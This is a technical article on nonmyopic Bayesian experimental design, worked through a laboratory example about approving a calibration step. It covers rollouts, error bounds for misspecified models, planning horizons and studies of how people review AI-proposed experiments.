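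The rule matched the full search on every context-parity fit, and adding irrelevant quantities barely affected it. But on the noisy version of CUBE-NM it took 1.24 times as much work as three-step search, so a laboratory would do better to run the search. Another check, which compares the latent plan only with two-step search, took 14% of the work of three-step search and recovered a little over a third of the points lost to the irrelevant question. On context parity it recovered nothing, because two steps are too few to reach the payoff. Passing either check shows only that the plan beat the alternatives it was compared with.

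The latent score may be better used to decide which candidates a search examines first. Sengupta gave three-step search a limited budget for each decision and had it examine candidates in order of latent score, but choose between them by their exact value for the label. This earned 0.061 points, close to the 0.065 of an unlimited search, while ordering the candidates by their two-step value earned 0.040. Because the choice still depends on exact values, a bad target would waste computing time but could not make a useless plan look valuable.

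A proposal can follow the same division. The system may use any target to find a plan, as long as the proposal states the total information the plan would provide about the original question. Calculating that total for one plan takes far less work than searching for the plan. The total is exact only under the laboratory's model. Sengupta also bounds how much an error in the model can distort a comparison between two policies.

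### Scoring a set of experiments together

The laboratory can also keep the same target and score several experiments together. These are the scores for every pair of experiments, with the compound as the only target.

| Set | Information about the compound (bits) |
|---|---|
| C and M | 1 |
| D and D | 0.219 |
| C and D | 0.119 |
| M and D | 0.119 |
| C and C | 0 |
| M and M | 0 |

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2019) turned this idea into a planning method in *BINOCULARS for Efficient, Nonmyopic Sequential Experimental Design*. At each step, the method finds the best set of experiments to run together, runs only one of them, and uses the result to find a new best set. The laboratory would find that C and M are the best set, run one, and then run the other.

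Jiang and colleagues prove that the value of the best set is never higher than the value of the best adaptive plan. If S is the set of experiments still to run after a first result y, then

max over S of [ Σ p(y) · gain(S | y) ] ≤ Σ p(y) · [ max over S of gain(S | y) ]

The left side chooses one set for all results, while the right side can choose a different set for each. A reviewer who computes 1 bit for C and M therefore knows that starting with C is worth at least 1 bit under the model. The score for two runs of D is also only a minimum, so to show that C is better than D, the reviewer needs to know the most that any plan starting with D could achieve. That maximum is also 0.219 bits in this example, but in general finding it takes a lookahead calculation.

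The method was designed for other goals, mainly finding the highest point of a function that takes a lot of time or resources to evaluate. On seven practical problems, mostly tuning machine-learning models, a standard greedy rule closed 78% of the gap between the best starting value and the true optimum. Planning with sets of six closed 83%. Much slower lookahead methods did about equally well. Sets of eight closed only 81%, and Jiang and colleagues warn that planning too far ahead can worsen results when the model is wrong.

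A set has no order, so the method needs another rule to decide which member to run first. Jiang and colleagues take the member with the highest immediate gain, or draw one at random with probabilities that rise with that gain. Which member goes first doesn't matter for C and M, but it matters a great deal in CUBE-NM. Sengupta found this with an existing method that also scores whole sets and then starts with the member that helps most alone. In one opening decision that Sengupta examined, the best set included the context, but the context helped less by itself than a single digit did, so the method chose a digit first. It never started with the context in any run and reached only 56% to 58% accuracy.

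A fixed set can also lose information in context parity. With two blocks of two bits, no noise, and three questions, the best fixed set contains the context and both bits of one block. It settles the label only half the time, so it is worth 0.5 bits, compared with 1 bit for the plan that reads whichever block the context names.

Replanning after each result recovers the missing half bit only if the system asks for the context first. If it starts with a bit from one block, its two remaining questions are too few to ask for the context and read the other block, so it can expect at most 0.5 bits. All three members of the set have an immediate gain of zero, so neither rule for choosing among them favours the context.

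When each question carries a penalty, looking only at fixed sets of questions can make a good plan look like a loss. In a case Sengupta gives, each question deducts 0.30 points, and the best fixed sets of one, two and three questions have net values of −0.30, −0.10 and −0.40. A reviewer who looked only at these sets would refuse to start, although asking for the context and then reading the block it names has a net value of +0.10.

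If the contingent plan names the same later experiments for every result, as it does for C and M, the score of the set equals the full value of the plan. If the later experiments depend on the result, the score of any fixed set may be too low, and the reviewer should ask for the value of the plan.

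## Testing a predicted payoff before and after the experiment

The proposal to run C, the calibration, includes a plan and a predicted total of 1 bit. The reviewer can test that prediction by simulation before approving C, and against real results afterwards. They need both tests because a simulation contains only the problems that somebody thought to include.

### Running both plans in the same simulated worlds

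A rollout is a simulated run of the remaining experiments under a given model and policy. The reviewer compares C with D, the greedy choice, by simulating many worlds. Each world is one random draw of everything the laboratory doesn't know: whether the compound is present, whether the instrument inverts, how noise affects each measurement, and whether the campaign halts early.

1. Write down both plans in full, and give the plan that starts with D the best continuation a planner can find.
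2. Draw a world from the planner's model, run both plans in it, and record the difference between their gains.
3. Repeat this in several thousand new worlds, and report the average difference with its standard error.
4. Repeat the whole comparison with worlds from a model that the reviewer controls.

As in the paired scoring by Dinkel and colleagues, running both plans in the same world removes the luck they share. If A and B are the two gains in one world, the variance of their difference is

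Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)

With separate worlds for each plan, the last term would be zero. In the earlier case with a 60% chance of a halt and a 15% chance of an unnoticed change, the two plans are almost equal, at 0.156 bits for C and 0.159 for D. When the plans share worlds, a halt lowers the gain from both, so the reviewer needs about 19,000 worlds to show the difference at two standard errors, compared with about 29,000 separate ones. In the base case, sharing worlds makes no difference, because C followed by M always gains exactly 1 bit.

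*Efficient Rollout Strategies for Bayesian Optimization* (2020) used this technique, known as common random numbers, to make rollouts less noisy. *Mean–Variance Risk-Aware Bayesian Optimal Experimental Design for Nonlinear Models* points out that it makes comparisons between designs more precise but doesn't reduce the computation each simulation takes. Iqbal and Rainforth's comparisons of policies for choosing among 16 candidates were precise, with paired 95% intervals that extended at most 0.003 either side of the estimate over 100,000 simulated episodes.

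The reviewer should also use different worlds from the ones the planner used to choose its plan, because the highest of several noisy estimates tends to be too high. If ten plans are equally good and each estimate has an independent standard error of 0.1 bits, the highest estimate is about 0.15 bits too high on average. Rerunning the chosen plan in new worlds removes this bias.

### Changing the model behind the worlds

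A comparison in the planner's own worlds can't reveal a wrong assumption, and neither can a recomputed greedy score. In step 4, the reviewer changes how the worlds work but not the simulated laboratory's beliefs. In the reviewer's worlds, the instrument sometimes changes after C, but the laboratory still interprets M as if the instrument never changed.

The score has to change as well, because the laboratory's own uncertainty would fall by the same amount in every world. The reviewer knows the right answer in each simulated world, so they can use

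gain against the truth = log₂ (final probability of the true answer / starting probability of the true answer)

If the laboratory's model is correct, this averages to the expected information gain. If the model is wrong, the average can be negative, so the laboratory would have done better to keep its original even odds. *Metrics for Bayesian Optimal Experiment Design under Model Misspecification* (2023) proposes a measure for the same purpose. It is the information gained or lost relative to a true model when the experimenter uses a different model to design the experiment.

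A laboratory that is 100% confident in a wrong answer scores minus infinity, so we assume this one never claims more than 99% confidence. Running C and then M gives these averages.

| Chance of an unnoticed change | Gain the laboratory reports (bits) | Gain against the truth (bits) | Right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.92 | 0.99 | 100% |
| 5% | 0.92 | 0.65 | 95% |
| 10% | 0.92 | 0.32 | 90% |
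| 20% | 0.92 | −0.34 | 80% |

Two runs of D gain 0.219 bits in all of these worlds, so C is the worse choice when the chance of a change is above about 12%. The earlier break-even value of 23% applies if the laboratory knows about the risk and therefore trusts M less.

When the chance of a change is 20%, the laboratory is right 80% of the time with C and M, compared with 70% with D. It still loses information with C and M because its stated confidence is far too high. If the committee needs only a best guess, it should compare the shares of right answers, and by that measure C stays ahead of D until the chance of a change reaches 30%.

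The reviewer's model can be the planner's model with one assumption changed, using a value from the laboratory's maintenance log.

### When a predicted margin is large enough

Sengupta proves a bound that tells a reviewer when a model is accurate enough to decide between two plans. For each plan, the difference between its true value and its predicted value is at most

E = Σ P(s) × (range / 2) × d(s) + Σ P(s) × |error in the final score at s|

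The first sum covers every point s at which the plan runs an experiment, and the second covers every point at which it stops and gives an answer. P(s) is the true probability of reaching s. The range is the difference between the highest and lowest values that the model could assign at any point. d(s) is the sum, over all possible results, of the absolute difference between the model's probability and the true probability. If two plans' predicted values differ by more than the sum of their errors, the plan with the higher predicted value really is better.

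Suppose a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one −1, as in Sengupta's tasks. The laboratory's model then predicts 1 point for C then M and 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 for two runs of D, a margin of 0.6. Suppose also that the instrument really has a 20% chance of changing unnoticed. High and low readings from M are still equally likely, as the model predicts, so the first sum is zero. But the final answer is worth 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 points instead of 1, so E is 0.4.

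Suppose also that D is right 75% of the time instead of 70%. Two runs then agree more often than the model predicts, which adds 0.045 to the error, and the answer they agree on is more reliable, which adds 0.069. The errors of the two plans sum to 0.514, less than the margin of 0.6, so starting with C is still better. The true values of the two plans are 0.6 and 0.5. If the chance of a change were 25%, the errors would sum to 0.614, more than the margin, and the bound would not show that either plan is better. This would be the right result, because the two plans would then be equal.

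The bound is useful because errors in parts of the model that neither plan reaches don't affect it. But it requires the true probabilities, which nobody has, so Sengupta gives a second version that uses the model and a limit on how wrong each of its probabilities could be. For the laboratory, the most important limit is easy to obtain. If the instrument kept its setting in all of 14 checked sessions, the reviewer can be 95% confident that the chance of a change is below 20%. They would also need a similar limit for D's accuracy.

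Larger models need far more data. Sengupta tested the bound on a simulated problem with five yes-or-no features, where the label depended on three of them together. Some models learned from data with the correct labels, and others from data whose labels were unrelated to the features. The table counts how often a model ranked one planning method above another, and how often the bound confirmed that ranking.

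| | Correct training labels | Unrelated training labels |
|---|---|---|
| Preferences predicted by the model | 772 | 565 |
| Confirmed using the true errors | 452 | 132 |
| Confirmed using as many validation cases as training cases | 100 | 0 |
| Confirmed using eight times as many validation cases | 244 | 60 |

Every confirmed preference was correct. A simpler bound, based on the error of the whole model, confirmed 275 and 0 preferences even with the true errors. Fewer preferences were confirmed with the validation data than with the true errors because the calculation had to allow for sampling error in 296 separate sets of probabilities. With as many validation cases as training cases, this allowance made the typical bound 7.8 times the true error.

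Sengupta also tried a shortcut that estimated the errors from held-out data without allowing for sampling error. It confirmed four wrong preferences, all in the tests with unrelated labels, where the held-out data came from the same bad source as the training data. A laboratory that checks its model against more output from the same simulator would make a similar mistake.

The reviewer has a simpler option if the laboratory has results from C, M and two runs of D for every past sample and later learned the right answers. The reviewer can then replay both plans on these records and count how often each is right. Where Sengupta had complete validation records, replaying the candidate policies led to better choices than choosing the policy with the highest predicted value after subtracting its error bound.

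### Longer forecasts can make worse choices

Yue and Al Kontar (2019), in *Why Non-myopic Bayesian Optimization is Promising and How Far Should We Look-ahead?*, turned the concern about relying on a doubtful model for many steps into a rule for choosing the horizon. Their setting is Bayesian optimisation, where the aim is to find the best point of an unknown function in few evaluations. The rule allows a planner to look j steps ahead only if

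φ(2) + α φ(3) + … + α^(j−2) φ(j) > ē × (1 + α + … + α^(n−1))

Here φ(i) is the benefit credited to the i-th step, ē is a limit on the model's error at one step, n is the number of stages left, and α is a discount on later steps. With no discount, the right side is the error limit times the number of stages left. If no horizon up to a chosen maximum passes, the planner uses the greedy rule. Someone still has to estimate both the benefits and the error, so the rule is mainly useful for making those estimates explicit.

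*Nonmyopic Global Optimisation via Approximate Dynamic Programming* (Airaldi, De Schutter and Dabiri, 2024) tested different planning horizons on a large set of optimisation problems, with 30 runs of each. One planner simulated a single possible future for each plan, and the other used a tree that branched over several possible results. The table shows how much of the possible improvement the planners achieved on a robot-pushing problem.

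| Steps ahead | Single future | Branching tree |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (greedy) | 58.4% | 58.4% |
| 2 | 77.9% | 83.4% |
| 3 | 70.4% | 84.6% |
| 4 | 66.4% | 85.9% |
| 5 | 61.2% | Not tested |

On another problem, the five-step planner with a single future scored 71.8%, below the greedy rule's 75.2%. Airaldi and colleagues suggest that longer rollouts suffer from mismatches between the model and the real function. That is plausible, but simulating only one future is probably part of the cause, because the branching tree used the same kind of model and kept improving. The single-future planner did improve with longer rollouts on one two-dimensional test function, from 77.2% at two steps to 90.2% at five.

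Planning further ahead can make a planner perform worse even when its model is exactly right, if it makes a new plan after each result. In Sengupta's example with 29 equally weighted cases and four questions, a planner that always looks two questions ahead classifies all 29 cases correctly, while one that always looks three ahead classifies 28 correctly.

The reviewer can ask which experiment the planner would run first at each horizon up to the one in the proposal. C becomes the better choice as soon as the planner looks two experiments ahead, so the argument for it doesn't depend on a long forecast. If an experiment is the best choice only at a horizon of ten, the reviewer should test it under several different models.

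### A payoff schedule

A critic's forecast of 1 bit for C doesn't show when that bit will arrive. Towers, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators*, developed Temporal Reward Decomposition, which splits such a total by time. It replaces the single output for each action with N + 1 outputs. The first N predict the reward at each of the next N steps, and the last predicts all reward after that, so they still add up to the total.

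The network learns from each step the agent takes. Its first output learns to match the reward the agent received. The second learns to match the first output for the agent's next situation, the third learns to match the second, and so on, with a discount for the delay. The final output learns from the last two combined. Each output needs its own error in training, because the network didn't learn the correct schedule when Towers and colleagues trained it only on the sum.

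Each new agent learned to play an Atari video game from the recorded play of an existing agent. Across three games, the new agents scored close to the originals, and predicting more steps did not noticeably lower their scores. In one run with N = 25, they scored 399, 1,444 and 2,756, compared with 387, 1,324 and 2,433 for the originals. Training was about 10% slower.

With N = 40, the schedule for *Space Invaders* showed a reward every eight or nine steps, which fits a game where the agent can hit targets only at intervals. In *Seaquest*, Towers and colleagues compared firing now with waiting. Waiting brought a similar reward slightly later than firing did, and after that the two schedules were the same, so waiting only delayed the reward. They mainly judged whether the schedules made sense for the game, which is weaker evidence than comparing them with the rewards that followed.

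For the laboratory, an accurate schedule would look like this.

| First experiment | Now (bits) | Next step (bits) | Total (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| C, calibration | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| D, direct assay | 0.119 | 0.100 | 0.219 |
| A test that settles the question | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The reviewer can see from the schedule, but not from the critic's total, that C's whole payoff depends on the next approval. They can multiply each later entry by the chance that the campaign gets that far, and they know when to check whether the payoff occurred.

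The schedule doesn't identify M as the source of the second entry, but a later method could. Ruggeri, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition*, trained networks to predict the probability of named events at each future step. In a simulated taxi with 10 units of fuel, the networks predicted that the taxi would collect its passenger after four or five steps. With 9 units, they predicted that it would refuel first and collect the passenger at about step 18 or later.

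Ruggeri and colleagues could check the predictions because the simulation was small enough to calculate the exact probabilities. The average squared error was below 0.001 for every event, but the largest errors in a run averaged up to 0.28 for actions the policy chose and up to 0.78 for actions it rejected. The errors for rejected actions matter to a reviewer, who needs to compare C with D, the experiment the policy rejected.

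*TalkToAgent* (2025) also splits a value estimate over time, by simulating the most probable future after an action. A laboratory with a simulator can do better without training anything, by averaging the gain at each step over its rollouts. Retraining a critic is more useful when simulation is too slow. The Atari and taxi results don't show how accurate such a critic would be at choosing experiments. A critic trained in worlds where the instrument never changes would also still predict 1 bit from M.

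### Approving one choice or a whole policy

A committee could also approve a policy based on its average performance in simulation, then let it choose experiments without further approval. This may be the only practical option when choices take milliseconds, as in an adaptive survey. But approving a policy leaves different things unchecked than approving C does.

Suppose the reference sample has spoiled in 5% of campaigns. In those campaigns, the policy runs C even though the record shows the spoilage, and then gets a useless reading from M. The policy still averages 0.95 bits in simulation, more than four times as much as two runs of D. A reviewer looking at a single request would probably have caught this bad choice, but it isn't visible in the average. The committee can reduce this problem by asking for separate averages for different kinds of record, including rare ones.

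A reviewer who approves requests one at a time can miss a pattern across them. If a calibration stays valid for a week but the policy calibrates before every measurement, each request may look reasonable on its own. Simulating a month of the policy's choices would show that half of the experiments are calibrations.

An average also depends on the model that produced it. Some adaptive clinical trials have a safeguard without this dependence, because the regulator's final test limits false positives under any interim policy. Hedman and colleagues consider policies trained entirely in advance particularly vulnerable to a wrong model, because no real result can correct them. *Characterizing the robustness of Bayesian adaptive experimental designs to active learning bias* reports simulations in which adaptive designs learned faster than random sampling when the model was right, but led to worse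 predictions when the model assumed a straight line and the truth was a curve. A committee that tested the adaptive policy only in simulations where the truth was a straight line would have approved it. The approval should therefore list the conditions that the simulations covered, and lapse when real results fall outside them.

### Recording the forecast

Before C runs, the laboratory should write down both plans, the predicted gain at each step, and the probability that each plan's final answer will be right. That probability, which is 100% for C then M and 70% for two runs of D, is the easiest part to test. The laboratory should also record who will check the answer and how.

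The laboratory has to keep the forecasts for campaigns that stopped early. If it approved ten plans for 1 bit each and four never reached M, the average gain was at most 0.6 bits, even if all six completed campaigns went perfectly. The reviewer can then discount the next forecast accordingly. (Using the same outcomes to train the planner is a separate matter, and some training methods forbid it.)

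### A calibration that goes stale

Suppose the instrument changes after C in 40% of campaigns, and nobody notices. The system's model assumes this never happens, so the system becomes certain of an answer whatever M shows, and reports a gain of 1 bit.

| | C then M | D twice |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast gain (bits) | 1 | 0.219 |
| Average gain reported afterwards (bits) | 1 | 0.219 |
| Right answers | 60% | 70% |
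| Information for someone who knows the error rates (bits) | 0.029 | 0.219 |

A reviewer would find that the forecast exactly matches the reported gain in every campaign. For C and M, the same wrong model produces both figures, so their agreement is no evidence that the system has learned anything about the compound. The laboratory would have been right more often with D.

The planner is also unlikely to find the problem by itself, just as a planner using a straight-line model never measures the middle of the range. *Learning to Outgrow a Theory* (2026) proves that a greedy planner can keep measuring a parameter in its model indefinitely, because the experiment that would expose a missing mechanism always scores zero. In the laboratory, repeating C just before M would expose a change. But the system's model predicts with certainty that the repeat will match the first calibration, so the repeat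 scores 0 bits even if the target includes the inversion.

*Metrics for Bayesian Optimal Experiment Design under Model Misspecification* proposes a separate score for experiments that distinguish between models. Suppose the reviewer gives even odds to two models, one where the instrument never changes and one where it changes 40% of the time. Repeating C would then provide 0.236 bits of information about which model is right.

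The most direct check is to run the whole procedure on samples whose contents somebody else already knows. If M is right only 60% of the time, the chance of no error in six independent checks is

0.6⁶ = 0.047

or under 5%. Since the system claims to be certain every time, a single error is enough to refute it.

Each of the six checks needs its own calibration, with the usual delay before M. If the laboratory calibrates once and measures six known samples in one session, the results will be all right or all wrong depending on whether that calibration is stale, and the chance of no error is 60%. The person running the checks should also hide which samples are known, so that nobody takes extra care with them.

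Six correct answers would rule out a 40% error rate with reasonable confidence, but not the break-even rate of 23%. At that rate, six correct answers in a row would still happen 21% of the time. The laboratory would need 12 correct answers in a row to bring that chance below 5%.

If no known samples are available, the laboratory can run D after M and count how often they agree. They should agree 70% of the time if M is always right, and 54% if M is right 60% of the time. The laboratory would need roughly 50 campaigns to have an 80% chance of detecting the lower rate, so using known samples is much more efficient.

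### A campaign that happens only once

Some campaigns can't be repeated, because the sample is unique or the work takes years, so the reviewer has only one result to judge a prediction by. Suppose the reviewer gives even odds to two models, one in which the instrument never changes and one in which it changes 40% of the time. If the final answer is right, the probability of the first model rises only from 50% to 62.5%. A wrong answer rules that model out. But if the laboratory had forecast a 90% chance of being right, one wrong answer would be weak evidence against the forecast, since the forecast allows for a wrong answer one time in ten.

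A single campaign also doesn't show what would have happened if the laboratory had started with D. If enough of the sample is left, the laboratory can run D twice afterwards, which gives a real version of the paired comparison. A reviewer who gave M a 60% chance of being right would lower that to 22% if both runs contradict M, and keep it at 60% if the runs disagree with each other.

The reviewer can learn more by testing the repeatable parts of the plan. Before using any of the unique sample, the laboratory can calibrate the instrument, wait as long as it plans to wait before M, and calibrate it again. If the laboratory does this six times and the instrument changes 40% of the time, the chance that all six pairs of calibrations match is again under 5%.

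## How well people judge experiments chosen for later value

A reviewer who has the results of all these tests can still decide badly by misjudging the value of an experiment that answers no question by itself. Psychologists have studied how far ahead people look when they choose their own questions, and computer scientists have studied how people use recommendations with explanations. Both bear on whether a reviewer would approve C, the calibration, though neither studied people making that exact decision.

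### How far ahead people look

Meder, Nelson and colleagues (2019), in *Stepwise versus globally optimal search in children and adults*, ran two experiments with 52 children aged about 8, 99 aged about 10, and 101 adults. The participants played a version of Twenty Questions in which they had to plan ahead to find the most efficient first question. The children searched as efficiently as the adults. Both groups were equally short-sighted, tending to pick questions for what the next answer would reveal.

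Nelson, Meder and Jones give an example of such a game in *Towards a theory of heuristic and optimal planning for sequential information search*. The player has to identify one of eight equally likely monsters and can ask only about certain features. Four monsters have one shape and four have another, so asking about shape gains one bit of information. Only three have a particular colour, so asking about colour gains 0.954 bits. But after asking about shape, the player can split the four remaining monsters no more evenly than three to one. After asking about colour, the player can split the remaining monsters more evenly, either two to one or three to two.

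| First question | Gain after one question (bits) | After two | After three | Average questions needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | 1.000 | 1.811 | 2.500 | 3.25 |
| Colour | 0.954 | 1.906 | 2.750 | 3.125 |

Asking about colour has an immediate shortfall of 0.046 bits, and the second question more than makes up for it.

People often play these games by asking whichever question comes closest to dividing the remaining candidates in half. Nelson and colleagues show that in this type of game, halving always picks the question with the highest expected information gain, so a player can follow the greedy rule without calculating entropies. Halving usually works well. In about a million randomly generated games with up to 18 candidates, it chose a first question that was not the best available in at most about 10% of games, even under the least favourable conditions. It fails because the player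 can ask only the questions on a list, just as a laboratory can run only a limited list of experiments. If players could ask about any group of monsters, halving would always be best.

Choosing questions greedily does little harm in the monster game, where planning ahead saves one question in every eight games. Language models playing Twenty Questions also lost little by asking greedy questions. In the laboratory, however, the greedy rule gives up 78% of the available information. Scientists also learn early what a calibration is for, whereas nobody comes to the game having learned to ask about colour first. The experiments by Meder and colleagues are therefore weak evidence that a working scientist would refuse C. They are better evidence about less familiar proposals, where the reviewer has no existing reason to expect a later benefit.

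Some people may use a different standard from information gain. Nelson and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that people who can make only one query choose the one that most improves their chance of guessing correctly. By that standard, C and a second run of D, the direct assay, are both worthless. Using this standard can also lead to the wrong first query when a second will follow. In an example with two categories and two features, starting with the feature that helps most with an immediate guess raises accuracy by 14.6 percentage points after two queries, while starting with the other feature raises it by 17.1.

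### Choosing a plan and checking one

A reviewer who thinks only about the next result could make two mistakes. They could refuse C because it scores 0 bits, or they could realise that they can't follow the plan and approve it without checking. Meder and colleagues measured neither mistake, because their participants chose their own questions and had no proposed plan to judge.

Reviewing a plan may well be easier than choosing one, since working out the value of one plan takes far less work than finding the best. For example, a reviewer can check the plan that starts with colour by adding up the questions it needs for each of the eight monsters, which gives 25, and dividing by eight to get the average. The plan that starts with shape needs 26 questions in total, so the reviewer can confirm that starting with colour is better, even if they would never have thought of it themselves.

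This works only if the reviewer thinks to look at the later questions. Nelson and colleagues suggest an experiment in which people rate how evenly the remaining questions would split the candidates after each possible answer to the first. They offer it as an idea for future research, so it may not work. A review form could easily include a similar step, in which the reviewer writes down what the laboratory could run after each possible result of C and how much that experiment would reveal.

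### Tuning an egg cooker with explanations

Much of the research on explaining proposed experiments concerns Bayesian optimisation. In *Explanation Format Does Not Matter; but Explanations Do*, Chakraborty, Koelle and colleagues (2025) tested 213 people online with a simulated egg cooker. Participants adjusted settings such as the egg's mass, its starting temperature and the altitude to try to make a perfect soft-boiled egg. They started with an optimiser's recommended settings, some of which needed correcting, and had five attempts at each egg, with feedback after each one.

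Everyone first cooked three eggs with only the recommended settings, then three more with the settings and an explanation of which ones to leave alone and which to adjust. One group of 71 saw the explanation as a bar chart, another as a list of rules, and the third as a short text.

Participants produced 185 perfect eggs out of 639 (29%) without explanations and 344 out of 639 (54%) with them. The paper also reports average success rates per person of 32% and 59%. These should match the overall rates, because everyone cooked three eggs in each half, but the improvement is about the same size either way. The average number of attempts fell from 2.39 to between 1.47 and 1.72, depending on the explanation format. The three formats did not differ significantly in success rate or number of attempts. Trust in the system rose slightly, and overall workload did not change significantly.

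Some of the improvement could come from practice, because the eggs without explanations always came first. The explanations also contained better advice than the recommendations did. For an ostrich egg, the optimiser recommended a yolk-to-white ratio of 0.8 when the right value was 0.7, and the explanation gave 0.6 to 0.7 as the range to try. A participant could do better by following that correction without understanding why the optimiser made its recommendation.

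The explanations concerned which settings would cook a good egg now, so the study didn't test explanations of later value. Every explanation was truthful, so the study also couldn't test whether people notice a bad one. Chakraborty and colleagues found no evidence of over-reliance, noting that participants had tried values outside the suggested ranges in 44.3% of successful cases. That shows some independence, but it doesn't show whether participants would follow bad advice, which is what over-reliance means.

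### Experts choosing between two proposals

Adachi, Planden and colleagues (2023), in *Looping in the Human*, came closer to testing how well people review experiments. They asked four battery researchers to use CoExBO, a system that searches for the electrolyte mixture with the highest conductivity. In each round, the system offers two mixtures and the researcher picks one to test. The first mixture has the highest upper confidence bound, which is its predicted conductivity plus a multiple of the uncertainty in that prediction. The system picks the second using a similar score that also includes the researcher's preferences so far. The system's explanations include maps of its predictions and Shapley values, which divide a score among the ingredients by how much each contributes.

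The four researchers picked the better mixture more often when they had explanations, and the search went faster. This was true for both a well-known set of ingredients and one unfamiliar to all four. Unlike the egg cookers, they could be measurably wrong about a proposal, although neither mixture was deliberately bad. One researcher relied heavily on the system's suggestions at first. Another kept to their own preferences even after the model had improved. Four people are too few to show how common either habit is.

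The upper confidence bound is a greedy score. It rewards uncertainty in general, but its calculation leaves out later experiments. The feedback favoured immediate results even more, because after each test the system estimated the probability that the researcher had picked the mixture with the higher value. A researcher who picked a mixture to learn about an uncertain region could therefore get a poor mark even if that choice improved every later one.

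Adachi and colleagues also prove what they call a no-harm guarantee. The weight on the researcher's preferences fades as data accumulate, so in the long run the search converges as fast as it would without those preferences. This protects the search from the researcher's errors, but it does not help the researcher recognise when a proposed experiment is a mistake.

Rodemann, Croppi and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Bayesian Optimization by Shapley Values Facilitates Human-AI Collaboration*, use Shapley values to separate two reasons for a proposal. In their system, ShapleyBO, the score of a proposal is m − λs, where m is the predicted result (lower is better), s is the uncertainty and λ is the weight on exploring. The contribution φ of each setting j then splits in the same way:

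φⱼ(score) = φⱼ(m) − λ φⱼ(s)

A user can see whether the optimiser chose an unusual setting because it should work well or because nobody has tried it. This would help a reviewer recognise an exploratory experiment, but not identify M, the sensitive measurement, as the reason for running C, because the score doesn't account for later experiments. Newer measures have the same limit. Nezami and Anahideh (2026), in *Building Trust in Black-box Optimization*, suggest reporting how far a proposed experiment is from earlier ones. A laboratory's first coin toss would be as unlike its earlier experiments as its first calibration, so this distance wouldn't show a reviewer which of the two is useful to later experiments.

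Rodemann and colleagues tested ShapleyBO with a second optimiser in place of a human user, using data from 15 people who had worn a back-supporting exosuit. This simulated user rejected a proposal when the balance between the Shapley values of the proposal's two settings differed too much from what the simulated user's own experience suggested. The resulting team did better than the optimiser alone for all 15 wearers. It also did better than teams that used other rules for intervening, and its lead was statistically significant for 10 wearers.

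However, the simulated user began with 90 data points and the optimiser with only three. When Rodemann and colleagues drastically reduced this advantage, every team did worse than the optimiser alone. A reviewer who overrides proposals without knowing something the system doesn't may therefore make the results worse. In the laboratory, the reviewer's extra knowledge is more likely to be about the instrument than about information theory.

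Physicists who study laser-driven fusion have a stronger reason to check each proposal, because their facilities typically allow only 5 to 10 shots a day on a few days a year. In *Human-in-the-Loop Meta Bayesian Optimization for Fusion Energy and Scientific Applications*, Luna Gutierrez, Ghorbanpour and colleagues (2026) worked with such physicists to build a system that proposes two laser pulses at a time. It shows each pulse's predicted energy yield, the uncertainty, and two breakdowns of the score by setting. Two experts chose between the pulses, using the breakdowns to check whether a proposal agreed with known physics before they accepted or overrode it. The search found the best pulse after four shots, compared with nine for the other methods.

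These shots were run in a physics simulator. The experts always had the explanations, so the comparison doesn't show how much the explanations contributed, and the study didn't separately measure whether the experts' overrides were correct. The system scored each pulse by its expected improvement over the best shot so far, so this score was also greedy. The experts had a budget of ten shots, enough to make planning worthwhile, but they never had to judge a shot whose main value was to a later shot.

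### Persuasion and the cost of checking

Explanations can make people more likely to agree with an AI system's output whether or not it is correct, as happened in several studies cited in *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026). The paper also cites attempts to counter this that reduced over-reliance but left people no better at deciding when to rely on the system. The written case for C could likewise make a committee more willing to approve a calibration, whether good or bad.

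Explanations don't always make people over-rely on a model. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes a fact-checking study by Warren and colleagues in which people saw a claim with a model's verdict and its level of certainty. Some participants also saw an explanation of the verdict, some saw an explanation of the uncertainty, and some saw neither. The explanations did not increase over-reliance, and participants often used the underlying evidence to spot explanations that were persuasive but misleading. Participants who said they relied less on the system used the evidence more, while those who said they relied more on it used the explanations more.

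A reviewer of C would have some evidence of this type, such as the instrument's maintenance log. But they can't look up whether M will take place, so part of the case for C is still a forecast, no matter how much evidence the laboratory provides.

Reviewers also have to make the effort to check. *VArify* (2026) notes that explanations and citations can leave users with a lot of source material to review. It also cites a study in which even experts in knowledge graphs, which are networks of linked facts, could over-trust wrong answers that came with helpful-looking diagrams. A neat tree diagram of 40 planned experiments might lead a committee to over-trust the plan in the same way. Checking C followed by M takes a few minutes, so a reviewer has little excuse for skipping it, but a busy reviewer of a ten-step plan may have to judge the summary by how convincing it sounds.

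The content of an explanation may matter more than its format. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes two studies by Chen and colleagues that compared giving no explanation, highlighting the inputs that influenced a prediction, and showing similar examples. Only the examples improved people's overall performance. This is compatible with the egg-cooking result, because the bar chart, the rules and the text all gave the same information. The laboratory could show earlier calibrations that the system proposed, noting whether M followed and whether the final answer was right. But Chakraborty and colleagues cite research suggesting that examples may also increase over-reliance, so the laboratory should include failures as well as successes.

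### The missing experiment

*Practical and Optimal Sequential Bayesian Experimental Design for Complex Systems*, a University of Michigan project, developed lookahead methods and investigated how human experimenters affect the design process. Whether reviewers can spot a bad plan is a separate question. The most useful evidence would come from a fairly simple study in which reviewers approve or refuse a mixture of good and flawed lookahead proposals.

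The participants should be people who already run or approve experiments. Each would judge 16 proposals from a simulated laboratory, where the researchers can calculate the true value of every plan. Every proposed experiment would have an immediate shortfall, so a greedy score would always favour refusal. The researchers would write a sound and a flawed version of each proposal, differing in a single fact. In one flawed version, the maintenance log might show that the instrument changes every few days, although M is a week away. In another, the budget might run out before M. Each participant would see eight sound proposals and eight flawed ones, and never both versions of the same proposal.

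The researchers would randomly assign participants to four groups. All participants would get the laboratory's records, so that they could find every flaw, but the supporting material would differ between groups.

| Group | Supporting material |
|---|---|
| Total only | The predicted total information |
| Reason | The predicted total and a persuasive written reason |
| Plans | The total, the reason, and the expected gain at each step of both the proposed and the greedy plan |
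| Questions | Everything the "plans" group gets, plus break-even questions |

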